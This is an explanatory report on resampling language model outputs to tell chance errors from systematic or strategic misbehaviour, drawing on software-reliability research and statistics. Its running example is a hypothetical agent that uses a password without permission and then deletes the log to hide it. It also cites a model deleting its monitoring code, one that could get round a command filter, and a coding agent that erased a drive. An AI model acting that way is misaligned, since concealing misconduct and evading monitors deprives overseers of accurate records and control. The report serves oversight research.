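# Resampling a Model's Outputs to Catch Deliberate Misbehavior

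## What happens when a model is sampled more than once

A large language model is a program that continues text. It picks each piece of its output partly at random, so the same input often produces different outputs. Resampling means generating more outputs after the first, from the same input or from the same point partway through a task, and comparing them. Programmers have done this for years to get better answers.

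People who oversee AI systems have another use for resampling. When a model does something harmful, they want to know whether it was a fluke of one run or something the model does reliably. If it is reliable, they want to know whether it comes from a fault in what the model learned or from something closer to intent. Running the model again takes little effort, and what they can learn from it depends first on where the differences between runs come from.

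### From scores to a draw

Language models read and write tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

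where T is a setting called the temperature. A separate piece of software, the decoder, then draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next position. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, stress this division of labor. The scores come from arithmetic that is fixed under controlled conditions, and the deliberate element of chance enters with the decoder.

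Suppose an agent (a model that can run commands and read the results) has to free space on a server whose disk is full. It has just written "The best thing to do with the old log file is to", and only four words have a real chance of coming next.

| Next word | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| compress | 2.0 | 84.2% | 60.9% | 43.4% |
| move | 1.0 | 11.4% | 22.4% | 26.3% |
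| keep | 0.5 | 4.2% | 13.6% | 20.5% |
| delete | −1.0 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 9.7% |

To make the draw, the decoder lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks a random number in that range. At temperature 1, a number below 0.609 gives "compress", one from 0.609 to 0.834 gives "move", one from 0.834 to 0.970 gives "keep", and anything higher gives "delete". Suppose the same model is run five times on the same input and the random numbers are 0.31, 0.72, 0.05, 0.98 and 0.88. The agent compresses the file in the first and third runs, moves it in the second, deletes it in the fourth and keeps it in the fifth.

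A higher temperature flattens the probabilities and a lower one sharpens them, so the chance of "delete" ranges from about 1 in 500 to about 1 in 10 with no change to the model. Many decoders also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.95 and the temperature at 1, the first three words cover 97%, so "delete" cannot come up at this step. An overseer who resamples an incident with different settings from the original run is therefore measuring different probabilities from those that produced the incident.

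Once the decoder has drawn "delete", the model continues from text that includes that word, and what follows will tend to fit it. The model may write a command that empties a directory, then plan a next step that relies on the freed space. Hydari and Iqbal describe an inner loop that adds tokens and an outer loop that turns finished text into actions and feeds the results back, and a small difference in the inner loop can grow in the outer one. They also calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token sequences.

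Two runs of a long task will therefore rarely match word for word, but this mostly doesn't matter unless the agent's actions differ. A person, a program or another model has to judge which outputs are bad and which are acceptable. Once the judge has a rule, each input has a misbehavior rate θ, the probability that a single sampled output for that input is bad. In the example, θ is about 3% at temperature 1, if the agent doesn't change course later in the run.

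The spread of outputs can also be much narrower than a user would guess. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows a set of model responses to a request for a made-up historical figure, and most of the characters are called Elara. A user who saw only one response could not discover this. One researcher interviewed for the paper complained that when comparing prompts, "a single output from model A could have also come from model B". An overseer who sees only a single incident has the same difficulty.

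### Seeds, and why temperature zero is not enough

The random numbers used in sampling come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces a fixed sequence from a starting value called the seed. If the seed, model, input, decoder and arithmetic are the same, the draws are the same, and so is the text. Hydari and Iqbal supply code that runs two separately loaded copies of the small model GPT-2 from the same seed on an ordinary processor. The two copies should write identical text.

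Setting the temperature to zero seems like a simpler way to achieve the same thing. The formula would then require dividing by zero, so the software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time instead, which is called greedy decoding. Since no token is drawn at random, one would expect identical outputs.

In practice, a model's outputs for the same prompt often differ even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

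A model's scores can differ in their last digits between runs on the same input because computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which varies with traffic, affects the order in which the sums run. Thinking Machines Lab rejected the common explanation that the order also varies because a graphics processor's many cores finish unpredictably, since the computations that a language model uses give exactly the same result when repeated on exactly the same batch.

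This shift usually doesn't change the output, but it can swap two tokens that are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and either "eggs" (0.500) or "butter" (0.499). After the swap, the rest of the text can be completely different. When the Thinking Machines team rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten routines took 42 seconds instead of 26 for the same workload. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes test suites and automated judges that rely on greedy decoding being reproducible when it isn't.

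Sampled outputs are as much a part of a model's behavior as its greedy output. In the example above, a greedy decoder compresses the log every time, so a thousand runs at temperature zero would produce no deletions, while a deployed agent at temperature 1 would delete the file about 3 times in 100. Joshi and colleagues argue on these grounds that deterministic testing underestimates rare but dangerous outputs. They distinguish bitwise determinism, where each run gives the same text, from distributional reproducibility, where individual runs differ but the frequencies hold steady. An overseer needs only distributional reproducibility to estimate θ.

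### Four ways to run it again

Suppose the agent worked for forty steps and deleted the log at step 31. The overseer has the transcript, a record of everything the agent read, wrote and did. "Running it again" could mean any of four operations, which the overseer would use to answer different questions.

Fresh samples start from the original input. The overseer gives the agent the same task on the same full disk many times and counts how often the log disappears. This estimates the misbehavior rate for the task as a whole.

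A rollout is a continuation from a saved point. The overseer keeps the transcript up to, say, step 20 and has the model continue from there repeatedly, to estimate how likely the deletion was given everything that had happened by then. Comparing rollouts from several starting points can show where the problem arose. If the deletion follows in 2 of 100 rollouts from step 10 and in 90 of 100 from step 20, the steps in between are worth examining. The same technique works inside a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran 100 rollouts per sentence of reasoning. They argued that one chain of thought is a single draw from many possible ones, and so a poor basis for claims about causes.

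In edited replay, researchers go back to a saved point, change something the model had read or written, and resample to test whether that particular thing made a difference. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "resampling experiments" in roughly this sense in its 2026 assessment of four security incidents. The term there means re-running the model from a point in the transcript, then editing the evidence the model has seen and checking whether its actions change. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute edited a summary of the model's earlier work and resumed the task from there.

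The method is also used outside safety research. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of search agents, deletes one document from a list of results, replays the run from that step, and attributes any change to the missing document "and to nothing else". If the decoder samples, a single pair of runs doesn't justify that attribution, because the second run might have differed even without the deletion. A sound comparison requires many rollouts with the deletion and many without it.

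An exact rerun keeps the seed and everything else the same. It can confirm that the record is complete enough to reproduce the event, and Hydari and Iqbal recommend it for finding out whether a change in behavior came from the prompt, the surrounding software or a new model version. It can't show how often a behavior occurs, because a thousand exact reruns only repeat the same draw. When the model runs on a provider's shared servers, the batching problem may make an exact rerun impossible even if the seed is known.

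All four operations assume that the agent's surroundings stay the same. If a web page or database has changed in the meantime, the second run takes place under different conditions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post on investigating such incidents, says that investigators must have saved at least the message history and snapshots of the file system. If the agent used live outside services, the post suggests that another language model could simulate their replies.

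### One act, three causes

The transcript shows that the agent deleted the log, and at least three different histories could lie behind the command.

The model may have deleted the log through random error. In that case, it gave "delete" a 3% chance, the sampler happened to pick it, and the rest of the run followed from that choice. If the model were sampled again, it probably wouldn't delete the log.

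The deletion may have been a systematic error. In that case, the model learned from the many clean-up scripts in its training text that old logs on a full disk are disposable, and here the file happened to be the only audit record. The same request will lead to the same deletion tomorrow, and the agent will list it openly in its closing report because the error involves no intent to deceive.

The deletion may instead have been strategic misbehavior, which is bad conduct that serves an aim of the model and takes into account how it might be detected. In that case, the agent had used a password without permission ten steps earlier, the log file recorded this, and the agent deleted the file to remove the evidence. If so, it should have less reason to delete the file when there is a second copy on a server it cannot reach.

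*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) identified 698 real incidents over six months from transcripts that users had posted on X. In one, a user told Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache, and it erased the whole drive. The paper describes this as a misinterpretation, which is plausible. But a single transcript cannot show whether Antigravity would erase the drive every time it was given those words or only rarely.

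The right remedy for a model's misbehavior depends on its cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. But if the deletion was deliberate subversion, the model will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive measures.

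The safety literature usually distinguishes harmful behavior by whether the system knows it is causing harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses "misalignment" for cases where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and "mistake" for cases where it causes harm without realizing it. Stochastic and systematic errors, as described here, are both mistakes. They differ in how often they recur, which repeated sampling measures.

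In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models on each question, usually at least 30 times, to measure how much of the models' error recurred. They split the error into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. The share due to variance grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The researchers interpreted failures dominated by bias as "consistent pursuit of the wrong objective".

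For a single act like the deletion, the numbers don't fully support that reading. If a deletion is scored as 1 and its absence as 0, the average squared error is θ, the squared bias is θ², and the variance is θ(1 − θ). The share of error due to variance is therefore 1 − θ, which only restates the misbehavior rate θ. A high θ is as consistent with a bad habit about log files as with having something to hide. A low θ doesn't rule out strategy either, since a model might reason its way to concealment in only one run out of fifty.

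Scheming, the most serious kind of strategic misbehavior, is pursuing aims the developers did not intend while hiding this from them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues define it almost identically, as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. *SchemeArena* (2026), a test of scheming in AI agents, uses a narrower definition in its guide for human annotators, which also requires a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power. In the log-file case, an agent that destroys the record to cover up a one-off goal of its own would meet the broader definition but might not meet the narrower one. The rest of this report uses the broader definition.

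Both definitions refer to goals, which are hard to establish in a language model. An observer can usually assume that an animal is hungry or afraid and infer what it believes from there. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's goals and beliefs are often both uncertain, so the same behavior fits many combinations of the two. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses a modest notion of motive, a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across a variety of contexts. Under that definition, saying that the agent deleted the log to hide something means predicting what it would do with a different log, or if a backup existed.

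Sampling the model again with the same log and backup shows how often it repeats the deletion, which helps determine whether the deletion was a stochastic error. A systematic error and a strategic act may recur equally often, so telling them apart may also require changing the situation.

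## Faults that vanish on a retry and faults that return

In the 1980s, Jim Gray studied why computers made by his employer, Tandem Computers, sometimes stopped even though they were designed to keep running when a part failed. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) sorted software faults by whether they recur when the computer retries the failed operation. A Bohrbug, which is solid like Niels Bohr's model of the atom, recurs every time. A Heisenbug usually disappears on the second attempt. Programmers were already using the name "Heisenbug" by 1983 as a joke about Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because the bug goes away when someone looks at it.

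Gray conjectured that most of the faults left in mature software are Heisenbugs. Tandem supplied its customers with about 4 million lines of code. He guessed that one bug per thousand lines survived testing, or several thousand in all, yet by his figures software brought down a given system only about once in 50 years. He reasoned that a bug that causes a failure every time is easy to find, so reviews, testing and months or years of use remove nearly all such bugs. The remaining bugs cause failures only in unusual circumstances, such as a brief device fault, a counter that overflows, or a race condition, in which two processes reach the same data in an order the programmer didn't foresee. These circumstances have usually passed by the time the computer tries again.

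Gray tested the idea on the spooler, the program that queues files for printing. Tandem had built it from processes that stop as soon as they detect an error. A partner process then takes over and retries the operation. If the partner failed too, Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug. He found 132 software faults in the spooler error logs of several dozen systems, and one of them was a Bohrbug.

That is a success rate above 99%, but it comes from a single program, and Gray described it as the only experiment he had done. He also cited a study of MVS/XA, an IBM operating system, in which about 90% of system software faults had a recovery routine, and those routines kept the system running 76% of the time.

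A retry tests for a Heisenbug only if something differs the second time. Gray pointed out that running two copies of a program in lockstep on separate processors protects against a broken processor but not against software faults, because both copies fail in the same way. Rerunning a language model with the same seed has the same limitation.

### What the bug reports showed

In 2000 two computer scientists at the University of Michigan checked Gray's conjecture against faults in the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database, three widely used open-source programs. The 139 faults they studied were all serious ones, such as crashes and security problems, that users had run into in released versions. They used the bug reports and source code to work out what each fault depended on.

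| What triggers the fault | Apache | GNOME | MySQL | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user's requests alone | 36 | 39 | 38 | Apache crashes when a browser sends a very long web address |
| Surroundings that will probably be the same on a retry | 7 | 3 | 4 | The disk is full |
| Surroundings that will probably have changed | 7 | 3 | 2 | A user presses "stop" at a particular moment in a download |

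Only the faults in the bottom row are Heisenbugs in Gray's sense. They made up between 5% and 14% of the total, depending on the program, while the deterministic faults in the top row made up between 72% and 87%. The faults in the middle row depend on conditions outside the program that persist through a retry. For example, a full disk will still be full a second later, so the program fails again.

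These results are almost the reverse of Gray's, and several differences between the studies could explain why. The Michigan researchers suggested that open-source projects add features so fast that their software never stabilizes, whereas Tandem tested its products heavily. This probably explains some of the gap. But if use gradually removes Bohrbugs, their share should fall from one release to the next, and in Apache and MySQL it stayed about the same.

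The two studies also counted different things. Gray counted events in a log, which records a fault each time it occurs, while the Michigan researchers counted distinct bugs. They relied heavily on the "How To Repeat" field in bug reports, and they acknowledged that people may not bother to report a fault they can't reproduce. If so, the reports would undercount Heisenbugs.

Gray observed real retries, while the Michigan researchers considered an idealized one, in which the system restores the program's complete state and repeats exactly the same request. In 1993, other researchers found that the partner process in Tandem's own operating system had recovered from 82% of software faults. But in many of those cases the partner had started from a different state, or had never repeated the task that caused the failure, or the fault had affected only the partner itself. The Michigan researchers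 excluded these cases, which did not meet their stricter definition of a retry, and calculated that only 29% of the faults were truly transient.

Later work falls between the extremes. In *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010) classified faults in the on-board software of 18 NASA missions. They called a fault that appears to behave chaotically a Mandelbug, and noted that engineers may not need to correct one if a simple retry works. Some Mandelbugs are aging-related, meaning the program can fail more often the longer it runs, and the remedy for these is to act before the failure. In *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers*, Chillarege (2011) estimated that Mandelbugs made up roughly 20% to 40% of the faults in a commercial product, and called this very comparable to the NASA result.

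Chillarege also found that the share of Mandelbugs seemed to drop as the product aged, whereas Gray's argument implies it should rise. Chillarege warned against generalizing from one product, but this finding and the Apache and MySQL figures together make Gray's explanation look doubtful as a general rule. An overseer who wants to know how often bad behavior is a one-off can't take a figure from ordinary software, because no single figure holds across ordinary software.

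### Running separately written versions

Retrying doesn't help with a fault that returns every time. In N-version programming, an alternative that dates from the late 1970s, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all of them on every input and takes the majority answer. Engineers have used two-version systems to control the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals in Gothenburg. The method can mask a design fault only when most of the other versions handle the same input correctly. Its advocates expected programmers working separately to make different mistakes.

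Knight and Leveson tested that expectation in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the 241 values each program produced per case with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

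The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in 9,656 cases, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight did. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 cases in which two or more failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. The programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case, which caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another. All 37 were among the 231. Every common fault that Knight and Leveson had found by then involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching doesn't explain them. It seems more likely that some parts of the problem are hard for everyone.

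The method's defenders, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, objected that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process and inexperienced programmers on a small problem, with too little testing. They said a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In an experiment at UCLA, the 82 faults removed before acceptance had included only one identical pair.

Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group hadn't published the figures needed to test independence. The group's specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ. A NASA-led group ran 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's on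 921,000 cases and also rejected independence.

Knight and Leveson have much the stronger case on the narrow question of independence. They didn't deny that voting helps, and their own figures show that it helped a great deal, though much less than theory predicted. A single program failed in about 700 cases per million on average, and a majority of a three-program system failed in about 40. If failures had been independent, that second figure would have been about 1.

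Mark Joseph, one of Avizienis's former students, objected that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the failing versions make similar errors, because different wrong answers produce no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has still failed. That is true of a system that has to keep an aircraft flying, but an overseer who only wants to know which outputs to examine can use the disagreement as a warning.

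Researchers still disagree about how much the method helps. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's review, *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence of some improvement over a single version but no consensus beyond that. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently at the very high reliability life-critical systems require.

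Cost used to be the other obstacle. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again now that language models write programs cheaply. But several samples from one model are not separate versions in the original sense, because the same weights (the numbers set during training) produced them all. Even different models may share errors.

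### Changing the input

In *Data diversity*, Ammann and Knight (1988) proposed an easier response to a fault that survives a retry, which is to keep the same program and change its input. A faulty program often fails on only a small part of its possible inputs, which they called a failure region. If the same information can be expressed in another way, the new input may fall outside that region, where the program gives the right answer.

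Radar data suits re-expression well, because radar is imprecise and a slightly different reading is just as valid. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), a progress report to NASA, includes an early version of the paper with results for seven faults from the interceptor programs. The re-expression moved every radar point to a random place on a small circle around its original position. The coordinates ran from −40 to 40, and the circles had a radius of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. If the program failed on the original input, it got up to three more attempts, each with freshly moved points.

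A single attempt with the smallest circle eliminated the failures for four of the seven faults. One attempt was not enough for the other three, and the table gives the share of their failures that remained after three attempts.

| Fault | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.2 | 99% | 94% | 75% |
| 7.1 | 80% | 29% | 3% |
| 9.1 | 97% | 74% | 7% |

The size of the failure region accounts for much of the variation. Ammann and Knight mapped cross-sections of two regions by testing points on a grid. They could space the points 0.2 apart for one region, but the other was so small that they needed a spacing of one millionth. The program failed at every point they tried inside the boundary of either region. A small change to an input therefore moves it out of a tiny region easily, but out of a large one only if the input was near the edge.

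When the chance of failing again varies from input to input, repeated trials of any kind remove fewer failures than the first trial's average would suggest. Let Q be the probability that a re-expressed input fails, given that the original did. A failure remains after n attempts with probability Qⁿ, so the overall share of failures that remains is the average of Qⁿ across all the failing inputs. For fault 7.1 at a radius of 0.01, one attempt left 59% of the failures. If Q had been 0.59 for every input, two attempts would have left 35% and three would have left 21%. The actual figures were 43% and 29%, because inputs with a low Q tended to drop out early, leaving those most likely to fail again.

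The calculation assumes a perfect acceptance test, a check that recognizes every wrong answer. Ammann and Knight acknowledged that such a test is known to be hard to design. An overseer of a language model similarly depends on a judge to recognize bad outputs.

### Where malicious faults belong

Gray classified faults by whether they come back, but not by how they got there. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) classifies them from eight viewpoints, including whether a fault arises during development or use, whether it is permanent or transient, and whether someone introduced it to cause harm. Of the 256 possible combinations, it lists 31 as likely.

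This scheme classifies persistence and malice separately, so one can't be inferred from the other. The long web address that crashed Apache exposed a permanent fault that nobody intended. Avizienis and colleagues also give the example of an attacker who heats a memory chip with a hairdryer to cause errors that get past a program's security. That fault is malicious but will probably disappear once the chip cools.

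A logic bomb, which is malicious code that does nothing until a certain date or event, is harder to diagnose by retrying. Suppose it wipes a disk on March 1, and an investigator restores the disk and reruns the program on March 2. Nothing happens, so the fault looks like a Heisenbug. But if the investigator sets the clock back to March 1, the program wipes the disk every time.

Avizienis and colleagues use recurrence to diagnose faults. If an error returns after the system has recovered, the fault isn't intermittent, and the engineers need a separately designed version instead of another copy. They don't treat recurrence as evidence of what anyone intended. Even for faults without malice, they say that telling accidents from incompetence is likely to take a board of inquiry or a court.

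Their scheme dates from a time when a program's harmful aims could be traced to a person, and it doesn't clearly classify an agent that deletes a log to hide its own misconduct. They define a malicious fault as one that a person, either a developer or someone interacting with the system, introduces in order to cause harm. No human wanted the log deleted, so by this definition the cause is an innocent mistake in development. Yet they also describe intruders as malicious "humans and other systems" that try to exceed their authority, and an agent that uses a password without permission fits that description fairly well.

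### How far the comparison holds for a language model

A model's weights resemble a program's design. They stay fixed after training and are the same in every copy of the model. If training gives a model a bad habit, every copy has it, and restarting one won't remove it.

The Michigan researchers stressed that a conventional program behaves identically if everything around it is identical. A retry works only because something outside the program has changed, such as the timing of a request or the load on a server. But a language model's randomness comes from sampling, so an overseer can restore the full disk and the old log exactly and still get a different result.

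A model's faults don't divide neatly into Bohrbugs and Heisenbugs, because its misbehavior rate θ can be anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas a conventional program's θ on a fixed input in fixed surroundings is either 0 or 1. Suppose an agent has deleted a log, and an overseer applies Gray's test by giving it the same task again. If θ is 3%, the agent will leave the log alone in 97% of such tests, and the deletion will look like a Heisenbug. If θ is 30%, the deletion will still look like one 70% of the time.

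Gray wanted the print job to finish, so a successful retry solved his problem. An overseer also has to consider all the other runs. If θ is 3%, ten thousand agents in the same situation will delete about 300 logs, and that 3% rate comes from the weights just as a rate of 100% would. A fault that appears transient can therefore have a permanent cause, much like a race condition, which rarely causes a failure but is always present in the program.

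The dispute over Tandem's 82% also has a counterpart in resampling. If an agent has already written at step 30 that the log is useless, a rollout from step 31 includes that judgment, and the agent will probably act on it again. In a fresh sample from the original task, the agent may reach a different judgment. The same deletion could then look like a Bohrbug in the rollouts and a Heisenbug in the fresh samples. Both results are correct, so an investigator who reports that a behavior "recurred on retry" has to say where the retry began.

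For a language model, the equivalent of re-expression is rewording the request. If the agent deletes the log when the user writes "free up some space" but never when the user writes "make room on the disk", the trigger is narrow, and the fault probably has to do with the phrase. If it deletes the log under every wording, the failure region is large. The equivalence is loose, because Ammann and Knight could use the known precision of radar to show that two inputs were equivalent, and nobody has a rule like that for English. Rewording also changes the probability of every token that follows, so an overseer learns very little from a single sample per wording.

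Resampling is good at separating two kinds of unreliability that look the same in a summary. For example, two models might each misbehave on 5% of the tasks in a test that runs each task once. The first always misbehaves on 1 task in 20 and never on the rest, much like the interceptor programs, while the second has a 5% chance of misbehaving on every task. If an overseer takes one task on which each model misbehaved and runs it 20 more times, the first model will misbehave all 20 times and the second about once. The developers of the first model can look for what its bad tasks have in common. The second model's failures may have no such pattern, and avoiding particular tasks won't help because it can misbehave on any of them.

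## What a given number of samples can show

An overseer who reruns one task 20 times can easily tell a model that always fails on it from one that fails one time in 20. Most comparisons are harder, because the behavior is rarer or because the risk varies less obviously from task to task. The number of samples an overseer needs depends on the misbehavior rate θ, written θ(x) when the specific input x matters. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this rate the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

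### How many draws it takes to see a rare behavior

Each draw on an input is acceptable with probability 1 − θ. If the draws are independent, all n of them are acceptable with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one bad draw is

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

If θ is 1%, ten draws give a 9.6% chance of seeing the behavior, 100 draws give 63%, and 300 draws give 95%.

Resampling an agent requires restoring its environment before each run. Otherwise, if one run deletes a log, the next run can't delete it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states the same requirement for its own repeated-trial formulas.

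The formula also gives an upper bound on the rate of a behavior that never appeared. Suppose all 300 draws are acceptable. Setting (1 − θ)³⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 and solving for θ gives 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of getting 300 acceptable draws would be less than 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, and reminds surgeons not to trust a new technique just because no patient has died yet.

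An overseer who multiplies the 1% bound by a million planned runs gets an upper bound of 10,000 expected incidents, not a best estimate. A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, an assumption about which rates are plausible before seeing any data. After 300 clean draws, two standard priors meant to assume very little put θ at 0.17% and 0.33%, or about 1,700 and 3,300 incidents. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that such priors can conflict, and that a cautious upper bound may cause problems in later calculations. They recommend basing the prior on what is already known about the event.

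To have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior with a rate of one in a million, an overseer needs about 3 million draws. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five small open models with safety training. With a single greedy answer per request, Phi-4 answered 1.0% of the requests harmfully and Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% harmfully. After 10,000 draws per request at temperature 1, Phi-4 had given at least one harmful answer to 27% of the requests and Llama-3.1-8B to 74%.

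The judge may have wrongly marked some of those answers as harmful. With 10,000 draws per request, a judge that made this mistake on one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The judge was probably better than that, since it flagged only 18% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B. Even 10,000 draws give only a rough estimate of a low rate. If ten of them are bad, the 95% confidence interval for θ runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

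Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original agent deletes the log 3% of the time and the altered one 50%. Each deletion by the altered agent then counts as 0.03/0.5, or 0.06 of a deletion. A hundred runs of the altered agent produce about 50 deletions, which count as 3, so the estimate is 3%. The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, and the team tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

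### Three ways to misbehave 1% of the time

Suppose a model attempts 10,000 different tasks once each and misbehaves on 100 of them. At least three patterns of risk would explain this:

- **Even risk:** every task has a θ of 1%.
- **Risky tenth:** a tenth of the tasks have a θ of 10%, and the rest have a θ of 0.
- **Fixed failures:** 1% of the tasks have a θ of 100%, and the rest have a θ of 0.

One draw per task can't distinguish these patterns, because a task picked at random has a 1% chance of going wrong under each of them. But if the overseer takes ten fresh draws on each of the 100 flagged tasks, the expected results differ greatly between the patterns.

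| Pattern | Bad draws expected among the 1,000 fresh ones | Flagged tasks expected to show no further bad draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even risk | 10 | 90 |
| Risky tenth | 100 | 35 |
| Fixed failures | 1,000 | 0 |

In a typical repeat, the first two counts would shift by about 3 and 10 by chance, so the overseer would be very unlikely to confuse them. A single flagged task is much less informative. If ten fresh draws on it are all acceptable, the overseer can rule out a failure that happens every time, but the result favors equal risk on every task over risk concentrated in a tenth of tasks by only about 2.6 to 1.

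The overseer must not count the draw that raised the flag. The 100 tasks were selected because their first draw was bad, so that draw is bad whatever the task's rate. If every task carries the same risk, counting those first draws would give 110 bad draws out of 1,100, or 10%, which is also the rate expected from fresh draws if the risk is concentrated in the risky tenth. The overseer would then look for a dangerous group of tasks that doesn't exist.

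The same goes for a real incident, which is usually noticed because something went wrong. If ten replays are all clean, the result is 0 out of 10, not 1 out of 11. That result is consistent with a rate of up to 26%, and the original incident shows that the rate isn't zero.

A faulty judge can produce any of these patterns. If the model never misbehaves but the judge wrongly flags 1% of outputs at random, the results will look like even risk. If the judge misreads something about particular tasks, they will look like fixed failures. New samples can't reveal these errors, so someone has to read a few of the flagged outputs.

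### When every draw is bad

For a given input x, the chance that n independent draws are all bad is θ(x)ⁿ. For an input picked at random, the chance is the average of θ(x)ⁿ over all inputs, written E[θⁿ]. This chance is the same for all three patterns when n = 1, but the differences grow quickly with more draws.

| Pattern | 1 draw | 2 draws | 3 draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even risk | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
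| Risky tenth | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Fixed failures | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The chance that a fresh draw on a flagged task is bad is E[θ²]/E[θ], the figure for two draws divided by the figure for one. This gives 1%, 10% and 100%, matching the fresh draws above.

The formula comes from research on separately written programs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) defines θ(x) as the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers are picked at random, both their programs fail on a random input with probability E[θ²]. If failures were independent, this probability would be (E[θ])². The difference is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Programs written by people who never speak to each other will therefore tend to fail together if some inputs are harder than others, as Knight and Leveson's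 did.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two similar coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The gap can be far larger with rare failures. For a made-up but plausible spread of θ with an average of 2 in 10,000, they calculated that a majority vote would need 17 programs to get the failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the programs failed independently.

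The formula suits a language model better than it suits programmers. Eckhardt and Lee had to imagine choosing programmers at random from a population. A language model's decoder makes a new random choice for every draw, and the draws are independent once the input is fixed.

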